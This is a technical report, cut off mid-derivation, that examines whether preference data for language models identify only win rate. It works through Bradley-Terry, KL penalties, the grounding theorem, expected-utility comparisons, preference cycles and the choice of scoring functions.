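# The argument that preference data alone identify only win rate

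## What are preference data and win rate?

Preference learning trains machine learning models on comparisons instead of correct answers. For language models, it usually comes late in development. A developer first trains the model to predict text, then often trains it to imitate good answers written by people, and then collects judgments about which of two answers is better. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field for statisticians.

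Each record in preference data holds a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response won. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on chatbots. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person chose the second answer. The record doesn't include a reason for the choice or a grade for either answer.

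Developers use such comparisons to train and score models. The usual score is win rate, roughly how often a model's response beats a competitor's.

### Where the records come from

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, break the process that generates preference data into four parts:

1. a distribution of prompts;
2. a source of first responses;
3. a source of second responses;
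4. a labeling rule, which gives the chance of each label for a given prompt and pair.

Whoever collects the data chooses the first three. They can't choose the fourth in the same way, because the labels depend on what the labelers prefer, and the only way to find that out is to ask them. In public datasets, the two sources of responses are often the same model sampled twice.

Whoever collects preference data decides which prompts to use, where the responses come from, and who compares them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes these choices for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human comparisons. Most of the prompts were ones customers had typed into an OpenAI test page, with a cap of 200 per user. The responses came mostly from models that had already learned to imitate human-written answers. About 40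 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

The more recent dataset for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is quite different. Participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT histories. One response in each pair came from a model with access to stored facts about the participant, and the other came from the same model without those facts. Before anyone saw a pair, a language model screened 100 candidates per participant and kept the 15 in which the stored facts made the biggest difference. Keeping 15 pairs at random would have produced different data from the same people with the same tastes.

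The labeler can be a language model instead of a person. For *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-centered models, the developers assembled more than 200,000 preference pairs with a frontier language model as the judge. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process in more detail. The developers sampled several responses to each prompt and had a judge model grade them, in most cases from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. They kept the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser, and dropped pairs whose lengths differed by a factor of more than 1.5. This differs slightly from the four-part scheme, in which the pair comes first and the label second. Here the grades helped determine the pairs, so the comparisons in the dataset are more clear-cut than a typical comparison between two of the model's responses.

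The collector does have some influence on the labels, because they decide whom to ask, but they can't also choose the answers those people give. Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors and wrote them detailed instructions, and they say explicitly that the result reflects the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

### From labels to win rate

The preference probability, written P(y beats y′ | x), is the chance that the labeler picks response y over response y′ on prompt x. A single label records only which of the two the labeler picked.

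This probability usually lies between 0 and 1 for at least two reasons. The first is that people are inconsistent. In the memory study, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they favored the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called a response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The second reason is that people differ. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same preference probability p and two labelers judged independently, they would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 72.6% agreement would correspond to a p of about 0.84. Real pairs surely vary, with some near 0.5 and others near 1.

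Preference probabilities concern single responses. To score a whole model, one also needs a competitor. The anchor is the distribution of competing responses against which the model is compared, usually the output of some other model. Win rate is then the average preference probability when the prompt comes from the prompt distribution, one response comes from the model and the other comes from the anchor:

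```
win rate = Σ over x, y, y′ of  q(x) · p(y | x) · p₀(y′ | x) · P(y beats y′ | x)
```

Here q(x) is how often prompt x occurs, p(y | x) is the chance that the model responds with y, and p₀(y′ | x) is the chance that the anchor responds with y′. The first three factors are weights, and only the last one involves preference.

A model's win rate therefore also depends on the anchor it is compared with. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to that of its predecessor, GPT-3, 85% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues improved the anchor by giving GPT-3 a few worked examples in its prompt, the same InstructGPT model's win rate fell to 71%.

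The anchor can change which of two models looks better. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two popular benchmarks, compare every model with one fixed anchor and use a judge model to label the comparisons. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 anchors on Arena-Hard and found that the choice of anchor affected ranking quality about as much as the choice of judge did. Very strong models made poor anchors. OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts could not help distinguish the other models.

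In practice nobody knows the preference probabilities, so evaluators estimate win rate by repeatedly drawing a prompt, getting a response from each side, and collecting a label, then averaging the results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a tie as half a win, while others discard it. The estimate can be quite noisy. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives an example in which one model wins 56% of an initial 50 judgments. If 56% is the true rate, an evaluator needs about 731 judgments for a 90% chance of detecting that the models differ. The arguments in the rest of this report mostly set this problem aside by assuming unlimited data.

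### The Bradley-Terry model and the KL penalty

With many possible responses there are far too many pairs to label each one, and most training methods fill the gaps with an assumption. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also underlies chess ratings. It supposes that each response has a score r(x, y), often called its reward, and that the preference probability depends only on the difference between two scores, through the logistic function:

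```
P(y beats y′ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))
```

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of about 2.2 gives 0.9. Adding the same number to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so we can learn the differences between scores from comparisons, but not their absolute level.

Bradley-Terry is a stronger assumption than it may look. It rules out cycles, in which people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. It also fixes the third probability once the other two are known, because the odds that a beats c must equal the odds that a beats b times the odds that b beats c, where odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Real labelers need not behave this way, and Zhang and Ranganath do not assume that they do.

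The other standard ingredient is a restraint on how far training can move the model. The reference model is the model from which training starts. Many training objectives subtract a KL penalty, short for Kullback-Leibler, which is a number beta times the following quantity, averaged over prompts:

```
KL = Σ over y of  p(y | x) · log( p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) )
```

The sum is zero when the trained model p matches the reference model p_ref, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on responses that the reference model seldom gives. A larger beta keeps the two models closer together. Developers use a penalty because they have only an estimate of what people prefer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of responses on which that estimate is accurate, and stops the model from collapsing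 onto a few high-scoring answers.

The reference model limits training, while the anchor is the opponent in an evaluation. They are often the same model, since it is natural to ask whether the newly trained model beats the old one.

This report discusses three training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a scoring model to the labels, usually under the Bradley-Terry assumption, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, subject to a KL penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model without a separate scoring model, so that its probabilities, relative to the reference model's, predict the labels. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on preferred responses discards the loser of each pair and trains the model to imitate the winner.

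### An example with three responses

An appendix to Zhang and Ranganath's paper gives a small example that later sections return to. One prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c. Labelers prefer a to b with probability 0.9 and b to c with probability 0.6, and the Bradley-Terry model holds. The odds are 9 for a over b and 1.5 for b over c. Under the model these multiply, so the odds for a over c are 13.5, which is a probability of 13.5/14.5, or about 0.93. If the score of c is set to 0, the scores of a and b are about 2.60 and 0.41.

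The reference model produces a, b and c with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. It ranks b and c in the right order, but it seldom produces a, the response people like best by a wide margin. This model is also the anchor.

The last column of the table gives each response's average preference probability, weighted by the anchor's probabilities. For a, the sum is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.931, or about 0.872. A response compared with itself counts as 0.5.

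| Response | Reference model's probability | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average against the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.931 | 0.872 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.500 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.069 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.407 |

To find any model's win rate on this prompt, one weights these three averages by how often the model gives each response and adds them up. For the reference model itself, the result is 0.1 × 0.872 + 0.5 × 0.500 + 0.4 × 0.407 = 0.5. Every model has a win rate of 0.5 against itself, because y is compared with y′ exactly as often as y′ is compared with y, and the two preference probabilities add up to 1.

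A model that always answers a has the highest possible win rate here, 0.872. This rate is below 1 because b and c occasionally beat a, and because the anchor sometimes answers a too.

The KL penalty lowers the score of a model that always answers a, since that model has a KL of log(1/0.1), or about 2.30, from the reference model. Suppose the training objective is win rate minus beta times KL. With beta at 0.1, the model that always answers a scores 0.872 − 0.230 = 0.642, which is higher than the reference model's 0.5. With beta at 1, it scores about −1.43, so the developer would do better to keep the reference model.

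### The claim

Zhang and Ranganath presented their paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They ask which ways of scoring a model respect both the preferences in the data and the frequency with which each prompt and response occurs. Their answer, which they prove, is that only a form of win rate does. (It is "a form of" win rate because an evaluator may first pass each preference probability through an increasing function, and then take the average.)

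In their discussion they make the stronger claim that "win rate is the only evaluation that can matter based on preference data alone". They conclude that all of preference learning should be understood in relation to win rate, and they judge RLHF, DPO and SFT by how closely each one maximizes it. Whether the theorem supports the stronger claim depends on how restrictive the two conditions are, and on whether being the only score that meets them is the same as being the only thing that preference data can identify. In statistics, data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it.

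## How does the proof single out win rate?

In the theorem, an evaluation is any rule that turns a prompt distribution q, a model p and an anchor p₀ into a number, V(q, p, p₀). The evaluator chooses the prompts and the anchor, and neither has to match those used to produce the dataset. Win rate is one such rule. An evaluator could instead count the prompts on which the model wins more than half the time, look only at the prompt where it does worst, or add a bonus for variety. Zhang and Ranganath exclude all three alternatives with two conditions.

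### The definition and the theorem

Definition 3.2 in their paper calls an evaluation grounded if it is preference-consistent and prevalence-consistent.

Preference-consistency concerns the simplest case there is: a single prompt x, a model that always answers y, and an anchor that always answers y′. Here the evaluation has to be a strictly increasing function of the preference probability:

```
V(x, y, y′) = h( P(y beats y′ | x) )
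```

The evaluator may pick any strictly increasing h, such as one that gives extra credit for near-certain wins. But the same h must apply to every prompt and every pair of responses.

Prevalence-consistency concerns mixtures. Suppose a company sends a fraction λ of its traffic to model p₁ and the rest to model p₂. The evaluation of this arrangement has to be the weighted average of the two separate evaluations:

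```
V(q, λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₂, p₀) = λ · V(q, p₁, p₀) + (1 − λ) · V(q, p₂, p₀)
```

The same has to hold when the evaluator mixes two prompt distributions or two anchors. Mathematicians call this property linearity.

Proposition 3.3 states that every grounded evaluation is an h-win rate, meaning win rate with h applied to each preference probability before averaging:

```
V(q, p, p₀) = Σ over x, y, y′ of  q(x) · p(y | x) · p₀(y′ | x) · h( P(y beats y′ | x) )
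```

If h leaves its input unchanged, this is ordinary win rate.

### The proof

The proof builds up from single responses to whole models.

1. Fix one prompt, one response and one competing response. Preference-consistency gives the value h(P(y beats y′ | x)).
2. Let the anchor give several responses. An anchor that answers b half the time and c half the time is an even mixture of "always b" and "always c", so linearity in the anchor gives the average of the two values from step 1.
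3. Let the model give several responses too. It is a mixture of models that each give one response, and linearity in the model gives the average of the values from step 2.
4. Let the prompts vary. Linearity in the prompt distribution averages the values from step 3, and substituting the earlier steps produces the formula above.

The converse follows directly, because an h-win rate reduces to h of the preference probability when there is only one prompt and one response on each side, and a weighted sum is linear in its weights.

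In the three-response example from the previous section, the anchor gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. By step 2, a model that always answers a has the value 0.1·h(0.5) + 0.5·h(0.9) + 0.4·h(0.931). With h(t) = t, this is the 0.872 in the earlier table. With h(t) = t², it is 0.777, and the values for b and c fall to 0.270 and 0.180. Step 3 then gives the reference model a value of 0.1 × 0.777 + 0.5 × 0.270 + 0.4 × 0.180, or about 0.285. So with this second h, a model compared with itself no longer scores 0.5, although each number is still an average over the same comparisons.

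The proof as written covers discrete distributions, where one can list the possible responses and give each a probability. This is enough for language models, which build responses from a fixed set of tokens (short chunks of text). If response length is capped, the number of possible responses is finite, so the proof needs only finitely many mixtures. An image generator with continuous outputs gives every exact image a probability of zero, so its distribution can't be built by mixing single images. Extending the proof to this case would require a further assumption to turn the sum into an integral.

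### What the conditions exclude

Preference-consistency excludes evaluations that ignore the labels. One example is a pure reward for diversity, such as entropy:

```
H = −Σ over y of  p(y | x) · log p(y | x)
```

Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many responses, and zero when it always gives the same one. A model that always gives a and one that always gives c therefore both have zero entropy, even though labelers prefer a to c 93% of the time.

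Adding entropy to win rate satisfies this condition, because the entropy bonus is zero whenever the model has only one response. But the sum isn't linear. "Always a" has a win rate of 0.872 and "always b" has 0.5. An even mixture of the two has the average win rate, 0.686, but it also has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.693. With any positive weight on entropy, the mixture therefore scores above the average of its parts. With a weight above about 0.27, it scores higher than "always a", even though it gives the worse answer half the time.

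The KL penalty contains the same term, since −KL equals the model's entropy plus the average of log p_ref(y | x) over the model's responses. Win rate minus beta times KL is therefore not a grounded evaluation. Developers can still use it as a training objective, but if they report the penalized number, they are not reporting how well people like the responses.

Prevalence-consistency excludes ranking accuracy on a stored dataset. To compute ranking accuracy, an evaluator takes each recorded pair and checks whether the model gives the winner a higher probability than the loser. Suppose that the dataset holds the three pairs from the example, with the response that most labelers prefer as the winner each time. Here are three models:

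| Model | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c | Ranking accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 of 3 | 0.500 |
| Nearly even | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 3 of 3 | 0.601 |
| Mostly a | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 2 of 3 | 0.864 |

The nearly even model ranks every pair correctly but gives the best response only about a third of the time. The last model misranks b and c, and ranking accuracy counts that mistake in full, even though it hardly matters because the model almost never produces either response.

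Mixing two models shows that ranking accuracy is not linear. An even mixture of the reference model and the nearly even model gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.225, 0.415 and 0.36. The mixture ranks one pair in three correctly, while the average of the two models' accuracies is two in three. Its win rate is 0.550, which is the average of the two models' win rates, 0.500 and 0.601.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* found that most leading preference-tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets, but that ranking accuracy and win rate were strongly correlated as long as the trained model stayed close to the reference model. Ranking accuracy may therefore be a usable proxy for win rate early in training, even though it doesn't meet the definition.

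### Are these the right conditions?

Zhang and Ranganath justify the conditions on the ground that an evaluation should respect both the preferences and the prevalences in the data.

This is fairly convincing for preferences. The labels are the only information about quality in the data, so it would be odd to reward a model for switching to a response that loses more often on the same prompt.

Prevalence is harder to justify. Most people would agree that a response the model gives half the time should count for more than one it gives once in a thousand requests, but linearity requires each response to count in exact proportion to its frequency and nothing else about the spread of responses to count at all. Win rate plus entropy also depends on how often the model gives each response, but not linearly. The model's frequencies usually aren't in the dataset, since the recorded responses may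 come from other models, and an evaluator can't learn from the data how to combine those frequencies.

The proof also relies mainly on linearity. Preference-consistency alone determines the score only when the model and the anchor each have a single possible response, and almost no real model does. In all other cases, an evaluator could take the average, the median or the minimum of the single-response values and still be preference-consistent.

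As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply that tests these conditions. The closest later work is *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026). They start from the same kind of records and also treat the preference probability as the basic thing the records encode. But they then ask how well the Bradley-Terry model fits that probability, and their review of related work doesn't discuss the theorem. Decision theorists, however, have argued for about seventy years about a condition closely related to linearity.

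### The comparison with expected utility

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern asked when a person's choices among lotteries amount to maximizing an average. A lottery is any option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. A model given a prompt is a lottery whose outcomes are its responses.

The proof's key assumption is the independence axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives a two-way form of it, in which a person weakly prefers lottery A to lottery B exactly when they weakly prefer "A with probability λ, otherwise C" to "B with probability λ, otherwise C", for any C and any λ above zero. The chance of C, which both options share, should not affect the preference between them.

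Linearity implies this axiom. If V(A) ≥ V(B), then

```
λ · V(A) + (1 − λ) · V(C)  ≥  λ · V(B) + (1 − λ) · V(C)
```

and by linearity the two sides are the values of the two mixtures. The argument also runs backwards, since one can subtract the C term and divide by λ.

The theorems differ in how much they assume. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start with a person's rankings and prove that the rankings satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if the person can be represented as maximizing the average of some utility function. Zhang and Ranganath put the average into their definition instead of deriving it, which is why their proof is so short.

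The definition therefore excludes some harmless evaluations, such as the square of a model's win rate. Squaring keeps all models in the same order, so an evaluator who used it would always pick the same model as one who used win rate. But the square isn't linear, because an even mixture of "always a" (0.761) and "always b" (0.25) scores 0.471 rather than their average, 0.506. A version of the theorem about rankings could allow such evaluations. That would fix a technical problem, but anyone who rejects independence would reject the new version too.

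The best-known case against independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has a version with 100 numbered tickets, one of which wins:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

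Many people choose L2 over L1, because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have $2,400 for sure. Many of the same people choose L3 over L4, because they'll probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. But L1 and L2 pay the same on tickets 35–100, and so do L3 and L4. The two choices are identical on the other tickets, so this combination violates independence. People who choose this way treat the outcomes as complementary, because how bad they consider getting nothing depends on what else could have happened.

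### Judging a model as a whole

A model's responses can also complement one another. Suppose someone asks a model ten times for a bakery name. If the model gives its best name every time, it may have the highest possible win rate, since that name does well in one-on-one comparisons. The user would still rather have ten different names. The value of the tenth answer depends on the first nine, and no choice of h can express this, because h applies to only one response and one competitor at a time.

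Fairness raises a different problem. Suppose that half of all users prefer answer a to a contested question and half prefer b, so the preference probability is 0.5. Against any anchor that gives only those two answers, "always a", "always b" and a model that tosses a coin between them all score h(0.5). An evaluator might reasonably think the coin toss is better, because it gives each group some chance of the answer it likes. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* generalizes an older example of this kind, in which a parent strictly prefers to toss a coin to decide which of two people gets something that can't be divided. It shows that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances conflict with the independence axiom.

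Many people do seem to have this preference. In an experiment by Sandroni and co-authors, a large fraction of subjects whose choices affected someone else's payoff preferred randomizing to any fixed outcome, whether or not the other person knew about the choice. The experimenters found little sign of this behavior in comparable choices that affected nobody else. The subjects who preferred randomizing were not using a linear evaluation, because under a linear evaluation a mixture can never be better than its best component.

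Rare disasters are a further difficulty. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom implies that any outcome, however bad, can be outweighed if its probability is small enough. Some people reject this, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, accepting a small risk of death. Linearity has a similar consequence whenever h is finite. If a model answers a in 999 cases out of 1,000 and gives dangerous advice in the other, its win rate is less than 0.001 below that of "always a", even if the dangerous advice loses every comparison. A steeper h could penalize losing more heavily, but it would also increase the penalty for harmless gibberish that loses just as reliably.

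A defender of linearity can reply that these examples describe the outcomes badly. If variety matters, each outcome should be a whole list of ten names, which one can compare with other lists. The philosopher John Broome defends transitivity in a similar way, arguing that if the context changes how someone sees an option, the description of the option should include the context.

This reply works well for best-of-N sampling, a common practice in which a system draws N responses from a model and returns the one that a scoring rule ranks highest. Suppose N is 2 and the rule always picks a over b. An even mixture of "always a" and "always b" returns a with probability 3/4, for a win rate of 0.779, above the 0.686 that linearity in the underlying model would require. But if the sampling and selection count as part of the model, 0.779 is an ordinary win rate. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation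 for inference-time alignment* (2026) defines its main quantity for preference data this way, as the chance that the selected response beats one from a reference policy.

For the bakery names, the reply requires labelers who compare whole lists, and a dataset of single responses doesn't record what they would say. Fairness would likewise require asking people to compare whole policies for answering contested questions. So linearity seems reasonable when each user sees one response and the benefits add up across users. When people care about the pattern of responses, the evaluator has to bring in that concern from outside the dataset, and the definition then excludes the resulting evaluation.

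### One h for every prompt

The definition is also questionable because it uses the same h everywhere. A win with preference probability 0.90 must therefore always count for more than a win with 0.89, whatever the two prompts are about.

Suppose half of all requests ask about a drug dose and half ask for a birthday rhyme. Model A has a win rate of 0.6 on doses and 0.5 on rhymes. Model B has 0.5 on doses and 0.7 on rhymes. Overall, B wins by 0.60 to 0.55. Now suppose the evaluator thinks doses matter ten times as much, and multiplies each prompt's contribution by a weight w(x):

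```
V = Σ over x, y, y′ of  q(x) · w(x) · p(y | x) · p₀(y′ | x) · P(y beats y′ | x)
```

With weights of 10 and 1, A scores higher than B, 3.25 to 2.85. This evaluation is consistent with every preference in the data, since on each prompt a response that wins more often scores higher. It is also linear in the prompts, the model and the anchor. The definition still excludes it, because the value of a single comparison is w(x) times the preference probability, and no single function of the preference probability can equal that product on both prompts.

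This exclusion would be hard to justify using the labels. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues point out in *ResponseRank* that someone's choice of apples over oranges and of bananas over grapes doesn't reveal which preference is stronger. The records don't show that equal preference probabilities on two prompts mean equal stakes.

The evaluator can avoid this problem by building the weights into the prompt distribution q, which they choose, and treating 10 in 11 requests as if they concerned doses. Ordinary win rate then gives A about 0.59 and B about 0.52, the same order as the weighted evaluation. This works for any positive weights on prompts, because it only divides every model's score by the same constant. But q then reflects both how often a prompt occurs and how much it matters, which fits poorly with a condition meant to respect prevalence.

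The statistician Leonard Savage faced a related issue in his 1954 theory of choice under uncertainty. His State Neutrality axiom requires a person to rank outcomes the same way in every state of the world, much as preference-consistency requires a higher preference probability to count for more on every prompt. Savage needed this kind of assumption to infer a person's beliefs from their choices. An evaluator of language models doesn't need it because they know the prompt frequencies, so they could let importance vary across prompts and still know how common each prompt is.

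Reweighting also can't capture every way in which prompts differ. For prompts about drug doses, an evaluator might care more about raising the preference probability from 0.90 to 0.95 than from 0.50 to 0.55, while for prompts about rhymes the two improvements might matter equally. Capturing this requires h to have a different shape on each prompt, but changing the prompt distribution only rescales h. The proof can allow for different shapes if step 1 uses a separate function h_x for each prompt x. The other three steps still hold, and the result is an average of h_x(P(y beats y′ | x)).

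## Is win rate the only thing the data identify?

The theorem establishes which evaluations are grounded, not which are identified. An evaluation is identified if unlimited data would determine its value, regardless of whether it is linear or treats every prompt alike. So an evaluation can be identified without being grounded, and a grounded evaluation can be unidentified if nobody made the comparisons it depends on.

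### What comparison data determine

Pukdee and colleagues define exactly what comparison records contain about preferences. Let P(x, y, y′) be the share of all records in which the prompt is x, y won and y′ lost. Their conditional preference distribution is

```
ω(y beats y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [ P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y) ]
```

The preference probability of y over y′ on a prompt is the share of their comparisons on that prompt that y wins. If 0.9% of the records show a beating b and 0.1% show b beating a, the probability for a over b is 0.9. This is the same quantity as in the earlier sections, but here it is defined only for pairs that someone compared. The definition doesn't assume that responses have scores or that preferences are free of cycles.

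The records also show how often each prompt and pair of responses came up, regardless of which response won. Pukdee and colleagues call this the comparison distribution. Multiplying it by the conditional preference distribution gives the distribution of the records, so even unlimited data can't reveal anything beyond these two distributions. Since the collector largely decides which pairs come up, anything the data reveal about people's preferences has to be in the conditional preference distribution. Two groups who valued the responses very differently but had the same preference probabilities would produce the same records.

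The data therefore identify anything one can compute from the preference probabilities of compared pairs, together with what the evaluator already knows, such as how often the model gives each response. This includes win rate, but also the share of prompts on which a model wins more than half the time and its win rate on its worst prompt, both of which the theorem excludes.

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, build a general method on this fact. They rank models by scores of the form

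```
θ = average over prompts x of  F( preference probabilities on x )
```

where F can be any known function (their statistical results also require it to be differentiable). One choice of F gives the Borda score, which is a model's average preference probability against all the other models. Another gives rank centrality. For this score, one imagines a rater who keeps switching between models and tends to switch to the ones people prefer, and each model's score is the share of time the rater spends on it in the long run. A third choice finds the Bradley-Terry scores that come closest to the observed log-odds. All three are well defined even if the Bradley-Terry model is false.

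Frauen and colleagues computed these scores for 20 models on 32,980 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. The three rankings were broadly similar, and the Bradley-Terry ranking differed most from an earlier published one. Rank centrality isn't an h-win rate for any h, because a model's score depends partly on how the other models do against each other. The data still identify it just as well as they identify the Borda score.

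### A cycle of preferences

This can change which model looks best. For example, a prompt might have three responses, A, B and C, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.9. The anchor gives each response a third of the time.

| Model | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Win rate against the uniform anchor | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
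| Always A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Always B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Always C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Even mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every possible model scores 0.5 against the uniform anchor. Changing h doesn't separate them, because the probabilities for each response are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, so the average of h is the same for every response.

Worst-case win rate is the lowest win rate a model gets against any anchor. Because win rate is linear in the anchor, some anchor that gives a single response always produces this minimum, so a model's worst case is its lowest number in the first three columns. A model that always answers A has a worst case of 0.1, against an anchor that always answers C. The even mixture has a worst case of 0.5.

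The even mixture is also the only equilibrium of a game in which two developers each choose a model and try to beat the other's. When both choose it, neither can do better by switching. If one developer's model instead gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the other can win 54% of the time with a model that always answers C.

Both worst-case win rate and the equilibrium depend only on the nine preference probabilities in the table, so the data identify them. If "the only evaluation that can matter based on preference data alone" means the only evaluation that the data identify, the claim is therefore false. The theorem proves the narrower claim that h-win rate is the only evaluation that satisfies the two conditions. Worst-case win rate isn't grounded, because prevalence-consistency would require the even mixture to score 0.1, like each of the three models it mixes, and it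 scores 0.5.

A defender could reply that worst-case win rate is made out of win rates, and that the players in the game compete for win rate. Zhang and Ranganath include such games in their account of win-rate optimization. Nash learning from human feedback, an existing training method, uses plain win rate in this game, and they suggest trying other choices of h. This reply supports their advice to understand preference learning in relation to win rate, but not the literal claim, because the minimum of several win rates isn't an h-win rate, and their definition of a grounded evaluation excludes it.

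Developers also have good reason to care about the worst case, because they may not know which competitors users will compare a model with. In the cycle, the uniform anchor gives "always A" the same score as the even mixture, even though an obvious competitor beats "always A" 90% of the time.

### The choice of h and the anchor

An evaluator who accepts both conditions still has to choose h and the anchor. Unlimited data would determine every h-win rate against every anchor whose responses people have compared with the model's, but not which of these rates to use.

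Suppose that an anchor gives two competing responses equally often. One candidate, which I'll call the steady response, beats each of them with probability 0.75. Another, the uneven response, beats one with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.45. Here are the averages under four strictly increasing functions, where logit(t) = log(t / (1 − t)), the logarithm of the odds:

| h(t) | Steady response | Uneven response | Which scores higher |
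|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.750 | 0.720 | Steady |
| log t | −0.288 | −0.404 | Steady |
| t² | 0.563 | 0.591 | Uneven |
| logit t | 1.099 | 2.197 | Uneven |

The functions differ in how much weight they give a near-certain win. Raising the probability of winning from 0.75 to 0.99 adds 0.24 to plain win rate, less than the 0.30 lost by lowering it from 0.75 to 0.45. On the logit scale, the same increase adds about 3.5 and the same decrease subtracts about 1.3.

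More comparisons wouldn't settle which response is better, because the evaluator already knows all four preference probabilities exactly. The remaining question is how much a near-certain win is worth. Even comparing the two candidates directly wouldn't help. If people preferred the steady response to the uneven one with probability 0.6, the steady response would beat each of the three alternatives more often than not, but the uneven one would still have the higher average logit against this anchor.

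The anchor matters in the same way. In the cycle, C is the best response against an anchor that always answers A, A is best against one that always answers B, and B is best against one that always answers C. An evaluator can defend a particular anchor by pointing to what users would otherwise get, such as the previous version of the product, but the labels don't contain that information.

### When every choice gives the same answer

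Under the Bradley-Terry model, the choice of h and anchor matters much less. If Bradley-Terry holds with finite scores, every strictly increasing h leads to the same set of optimal models, and these models maximize win rate against every anchor (Zhang and Ranganath, Proposition 4.1). This result assumes that there is no KL penalty and that the developer can choose a model that reaches the optimum.

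The proof is short:

1. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability that y beats y′ increases with the score of y.
2. So for any competitor y′, the response with the highest score has the highest chance of winning.
3. A strictly increasing h preserves this order, and so does averaging over competitors, whatever the anchor.
4. A model is therefore optimal exactly when, on each prompt, it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or spreads it among several that tie for the highest score.

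In the running example with responses a, b and c, "always a" is therefore the best model for any h and any anchor.

The steady and uneven responses can't both fit the Bradley-Terry model. The steady response beats both competitors equally often, which would mean the competitors have equal scores. The uneven response would then have to beat both equally often too.

The proof only requires that each prompt have a response that does at least as well against every competitor as any other response does. This is much weaker than the full Bradley-Terry model, which requires exact logistic probabilities. But it is stronger than requiring a response that beats each of the others more than half the time, as the steady response shows.

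The proposition covers only the best models. When an evaluator has to choose between two imperfect models, different choices of h can still give different answers, even if Bradley-Terry holds. In the running example, a model that always gives b has a higher plain win rate against the usual anchor than a model that gives a with probability 0.18 and c otherwise (0.500 to 0.491). But it scores lower under the logit (−0.058 to 0.005), because the logit gives more weight to a's large lead over the other responses.

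A KL penalty removes the agreement at the optimum too, because the size of the differences in h relative to the penalty now matters, not just their order. For example, doubling h has the same effect as halving beta. With beta at 1 in the running example, the model that maximizes plain win rate minus the penalty gives *a* about 14% of the time, while the model that maximizes logit win rate minus the same penalty gives *a* 54% of the time.

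### One label per pair

A practical argument for plain win rate is that each record holds only one label, whereas the identification argument treats preference probabilities as known. Long responses rarely repeat word for word, so in many datasets each pair appears only once.

Let t be the preference probability for one pair, and let the label L be 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. An estimator of h(t) that sees only this label can do no more than assign one number, g(1), to a win and another, g(0), to a loss. Its average value is

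```
t · g(1) + (1 − t) · g(0)  =  g(0) + t · [ g(1) − g(0) ]
```

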